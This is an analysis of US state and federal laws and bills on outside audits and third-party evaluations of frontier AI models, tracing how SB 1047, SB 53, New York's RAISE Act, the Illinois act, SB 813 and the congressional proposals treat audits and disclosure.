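Companies that sign the European Code promise to have outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with some exceptions. No American state or federal law in force in December 2026 requires this. California requires the largest developers to disclose the extent to which outsiders were involved in assessing a new model, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028, but the auditors will check whether a company has followed its own safety rules and won't have to test its models. California's legislators twice put a requirement for outside audits into a bill, but the governor vetoed the first bill and the legislators removed the requirement from the second.

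### The audit in SB 1047

The first bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024), passed the California Legislature in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. From January 2026, their developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have had access to unredacted documents and reported any failure to comply with the law. The developer would have published the report with redactions, and the state's Attorney General could have read all of it. The state could also have fined auditors who deliberately misrepresented what they found.

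The bill came closer to requiring external reproducibility than any of its successors. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to record its risk tests in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". The developer would have had to keep this record but not necessarily publish it, so mainly auditors would have benefited.

SB 1047 would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024 (Tech Policy Press). He agreed that developers needed safety protocols, but he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, which he asked a group of experts to provide. Bommasani, who led the first transparency index, was a lead author of their report, published in June 2025.

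### How SB 53 lost its audit

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to carry out the experts' recommendations. It relied on disclosure and didn't ban any releases. Its sponsors acknowledged that parts of it mirrored the transparency index, and the resemblance is clearest in the July 2025 draft. That draft would have required developers to state how far their risk assessments were "reproducible by external entities", which is almost word for word the fourth level of disclosure.

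The July draft did not at first require audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called this arguably the most significant difference from New York's bill, and Wiener agreed to add an audit requirement. Starting in 2030, independent auditors would have checked each year whether developers were following their safety protocols. The delay was meant to give the auditing industry four years to grow.

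In early September the audit came out again, along with most of what the draft had required developers to disclose about outside testers:

| Subject | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Annual outside audit | From 2030 | None |
| Findings of outside testers under contract | Published | Summarized, if they form part of the company's own risk assessment |
| Testers' access before release | Time and extent published | No duty |
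| Testers' independence | Stated | No duty |
| Limits on what testers may tell the public or officials | Stated | No duty |
| Whether outsiders could reproduce the assessments | Stated | No duty |
| Risks from models used only inside the company | Published | Confidential summary for the state's emergency office |

Losing the disclosures about testers may have mattered more than losing the audit, because the disclosures would have applied years earlier. They would probably have required OpenAI to reveal that METR's report on GPT-5 needed the company's approval. Readers know this only because METR chose to mention it. The July draft also protected organizations that assess risks for a developer if they reported a catastrophic risk to the authorities, but the September amendments removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections.

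In its analysis of the new version, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes these cuts to "opposition concerns" but doesn't name the opponents who wanted the audit removed. At a hearing on September 11, Wiener said he had worked on the amendments with stakeholders "including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, also said they resulted from negotiations with the governor's staff and others (transcript in CalMatters, 2025). Newsom's office therefore helped shape the final text, but that doesn't prove it asked for the audit to be removed.

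Even with the audit removed, the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology associations TechNet and CCIA still opposed the bill unless it was amended further. Anthropic supported it. The Assembly passed it by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

### A duty to describe, not to be tested

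The law as signed requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model (one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations). Most developers need to report only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" (quoted by DLA Piper, 2025).

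That last phrase requires a company to describe its use of outside evaluators. The company can comply by saying it used none, and if it did use them, it doesn't have to name them or explain what access they had. A company could argue that a bare mention of unnamed testers, like the one in Google's May 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, is enough.

Two other parts of the law strengthen the description requirement. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess risks. So a company that promises outside testing in its framework but skips it breaks the law. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in the July bill. That is 0.2% of annual revenue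 for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, and a negligible share of Google's.

The rules on timing are much clearer than the voluntary promises of 2023 and 2024. If the law had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the model had passed its computing threshold, Google could not have waited 22 days to publish a model card. Calling the release "experimental" would hardly have helped, because under the law a developer deploys a model by making it available for others to use. OpenAI published nothing about GPT-4.1 on the grounds that other models were better. That reason would not have worked either, because the threshold depends on the number of computing operations, not on how the model compares with its rivals.

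### What a transparency report contains

A company can put the required information in its usual system card or model card. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5 shows how little of a card's content the law requires. The card's executive summary gives Anthropic's conclusion about chemical and biological weapons and the main reason for it, but no scores.

For this kind of risk, California's law requires little more than summaries of the assessment and its results. It encourages developers to disclose more but doesn't require them to. A company could therefore stop publishing the detailed results that make a system card useful to a skeptical reader and still comply with this part of the law.

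Anthropic is also a poor example of the law changing behavior, because it was already publishing detailed risk results in May 2025, before SB 53 was finalized. The duty to publish should matter more for companies that had published late or not at all. But Google published its card for Gemini 3 Pro on launch day in November 2025, six weeks before the law took effect. Google may have been preparing for the law or responding to criticism.

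### The argument about audits

Newsom's experts had called for third-party assessment as well as transparency. They argued that thousands of people are willing to test models, and that these outsiders are more varied than a company's staff and have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. The Assembly committee, which compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams, relied on this argument when it added the audit in July.

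The argument applies poorly to the audit, because one auditing firm can't supply thousands of testers and has a contract with the company it is judging. The experts distinguished third parties from "second-party contractors". Their reasons support a safe harbor for uninvited researchers at least as well as they support a paid annual audit. An auditor's advantage is access to internal records, which uninvited researchers are very unlikely to get.

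In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that without robust outside verification, California may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. This seems right. If a developer promises to run ten tests on every model but runs only five, its summary may look the same as if it had run all ten. The state would probably learn about the missing tests only from an employee, and SB 53 protects employees who report violations only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents.

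The main objection to audits was that nobody was ready to do them. People who commented on the experts' draft in spring 2025 said that the market was immature, standards were lacking, and evaluators had difficulty getting access to models. The first two were good reasons to wait, and the July bill delayed audits until 2030. The third is closer to an argument for a legal duty, because a law can require access. The committee added that the market might never mature without a legal duty, since developers have little reason to pay for an audit that nobody requires.

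Others doubt that lawmakers should go beyond disclosure yet. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. That argument is stronger against fixed safety standards than against the California audit, which would have checked whether companies followed rules they had written themselves.

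Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked at the September hearing how legislators could know that the bill would not stifle innovation. By then it was hard to see how it would. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argued that OpenAI's similar complaints looked even weaker because the bill did not require audits and its duties applied only to the biggest companies.

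### New York dropped its audit and Illinois kept one

New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, lost an audit requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a version that required an annual independent audit and had the developer publish a summary report and send it to state officials. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and signed the amendments the following March. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amended law drops the audit. It also drops a ban on releasing models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

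New York's amended RAISE Act is almost a copy of California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, including the phrase about the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

In *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, MultiState expected advocates to keep pushing for audits. They succeeded in Illinois, where Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue,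 and the audits begin in 2028. The Illinois Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

The details below come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text partway through the legislature, so the signed law may differ. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and take no copies or notes.

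The audit report must list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kind of information they reviewed. These disclosures would clearly improve on the outside testers' reports that *Audit Cards* scored. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The first of the audit's two weaknesses is that it covers only compliance with the act, which mainly requires a company to publish a framework, follow it and report on its models. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran every test it promised, but has no duty to repeat a test or judge whether the tests were any good. Stelling and colleagues found that many frameworks are vague, and an auditor can hardly fail a company that promised only to consider something. California's July draft would have partly fixed this by having auditors also judge whether a company's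 protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions.

The other weakness is that state officials may see no more than the public does. The engrossed bill gives the Attorney General access to the audit report "with redactions". Another clause keeps unredacted copies held by the state out of public records, so the drafters evidently expected officials to have some. But unlike SB 1047, the bill doesn't clearly entitle them to any.

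| Bill or law | Annual outside audit | Who would see the report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | From 2026 | The public, with redactions, and the Attorney General in full |
| SB 53, July 2025 | From 2030 | The Attorney General, in a high-level summary |
| SB 53 as signed | None | Nobody |
| RAISE Act before amendment | Yes | The public, with redactions, and state officials |
| RAISE Act as amended | None | Nobody |
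| Illinois act (engrossed text) | From 2028 | The public and state officials, with redactions |

### California's approved auditors

In September 2026, Newsom signed California's SB 813, which requires a state agency to work out by January 2028 how to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The auditors must be free of the developer's control, and they can charge market rates as long as payment doesn't depend on the findings. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or removing auditors for reasons such as conflicts of interest and misleading reports. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors (CIO Dive).

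The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states explicitly that no developer has to hire an auditor. A developer that volunteers for an audit gets a modest legal benefit, since a court hearing a claim that its AI caused harm can treat the audit as relevant, though not conclusive.

The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. The bill may not achieve much on its own, because a company with something to hide can choose not to apply. It could be more useful alongside the Illinois act, because in 2028 the largest developers will need auditors with proven competence, and California will be starting to certify some. That would largely answer the objection that nobody is ready to do the audits.

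### Reporting to the federal government

Federal officials have sometimes had a right to information that the public did not get. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government, including the results of their red-team safety tests. It used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations that California later adopted. Disclosure to the government therefore reached the description rung, and possibly the demonstration rung if a company supplied enough detail. The order did not require outsiders to run the tests or companies to publish the results. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025.

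His own order of June 2026 calls for a "voluntary framework" that would let the government examine top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. Government testers could run their own evaluations instead of relying on the developer's results. That would be one level of disclosure above Biden's order, but developers would have no legal duty to provide it.

This may not be fully voluntary in practice. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1. That gives other developers a strong reason to volunteer. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing.

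The public can't judge whether the government is using this access well. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials were still withholding information about the framework in early November. Some test results may need to stay secret, but the same reasons don't obviously apply to the framework's rules. CAISI had already published 69 pages on how it tested DeepSeek's models.

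### The proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. One of them would require outside audits of advanced AI developers.

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill by two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, with Democrat Lori Trahan among its first cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements as model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. The sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

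By December, Trahan had a revised version and two rivals had appeared: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October.

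| Proposal | Who would check models | Power over releases | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluations under a new federal regulator | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Remain |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluations under a new federal regulator | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Remain |
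| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | The government could block a model and require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Remain |
| Anthropic's bill | Evaluators, who would not need a license | The government would have to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent | Some overridden |

The original FRONTIER Act covers the first two levels most clearly, through its model cards and risk frameworks. The main changes in all four proposals are at the third level, where somebody other than the developer would examine the model. The SAFE AI draft goes furthest at this level. Its evaluators would work for the government, so a company could not dismiss them the way it could end a voluntary arrangement. But most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after passage, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would have begun in mid-2028, after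 the Illinois audits.

A regulator needs to see test results before it can approve or block a model, but it doesn't need to show them to anyone else. The MONITOR Act could give officials strong evidence while the public learned only that they had approved the model. At the fourth level, reproduction, a federal evaluator might be able to repeat a developer's test, which would be valuable for hazardous biology. Independent researchers could repeat it only if the developer or the government also released the materials.

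Safety advocates objected that Anthropic's bill was too weak, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Its most serious weakness is probably the high standard for blocking a model. Even if a test shows that a model gives novices substantial help with a virus, it can't show that anyone is about to use that help, so a court might not find a catastrophe imminent until too late.

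The decision not to require a license for evaluators is more debatable. Licensing would make it harder for a developer to hire a friendly or incompetent firm, especially if the regulator could withdraw the license. It would also let the government decide who may evaluate American AI companies, at a time when members of Congress are asking whether officials have blocked some of CAISI's findings. California's voluntary designation has less of this problem because evaluators that the state rejects can still work. Illinois requires evaluators to be competent and independent but doesn't require a license.

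Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough." The wording matters for audits because Illinois is the only state that has enacted a duty to undergo outside audits, and that duty doesn't begin until January 2028. If Congress overrides it before then, no frontier developer will have had to undergo an outside audit under American law.
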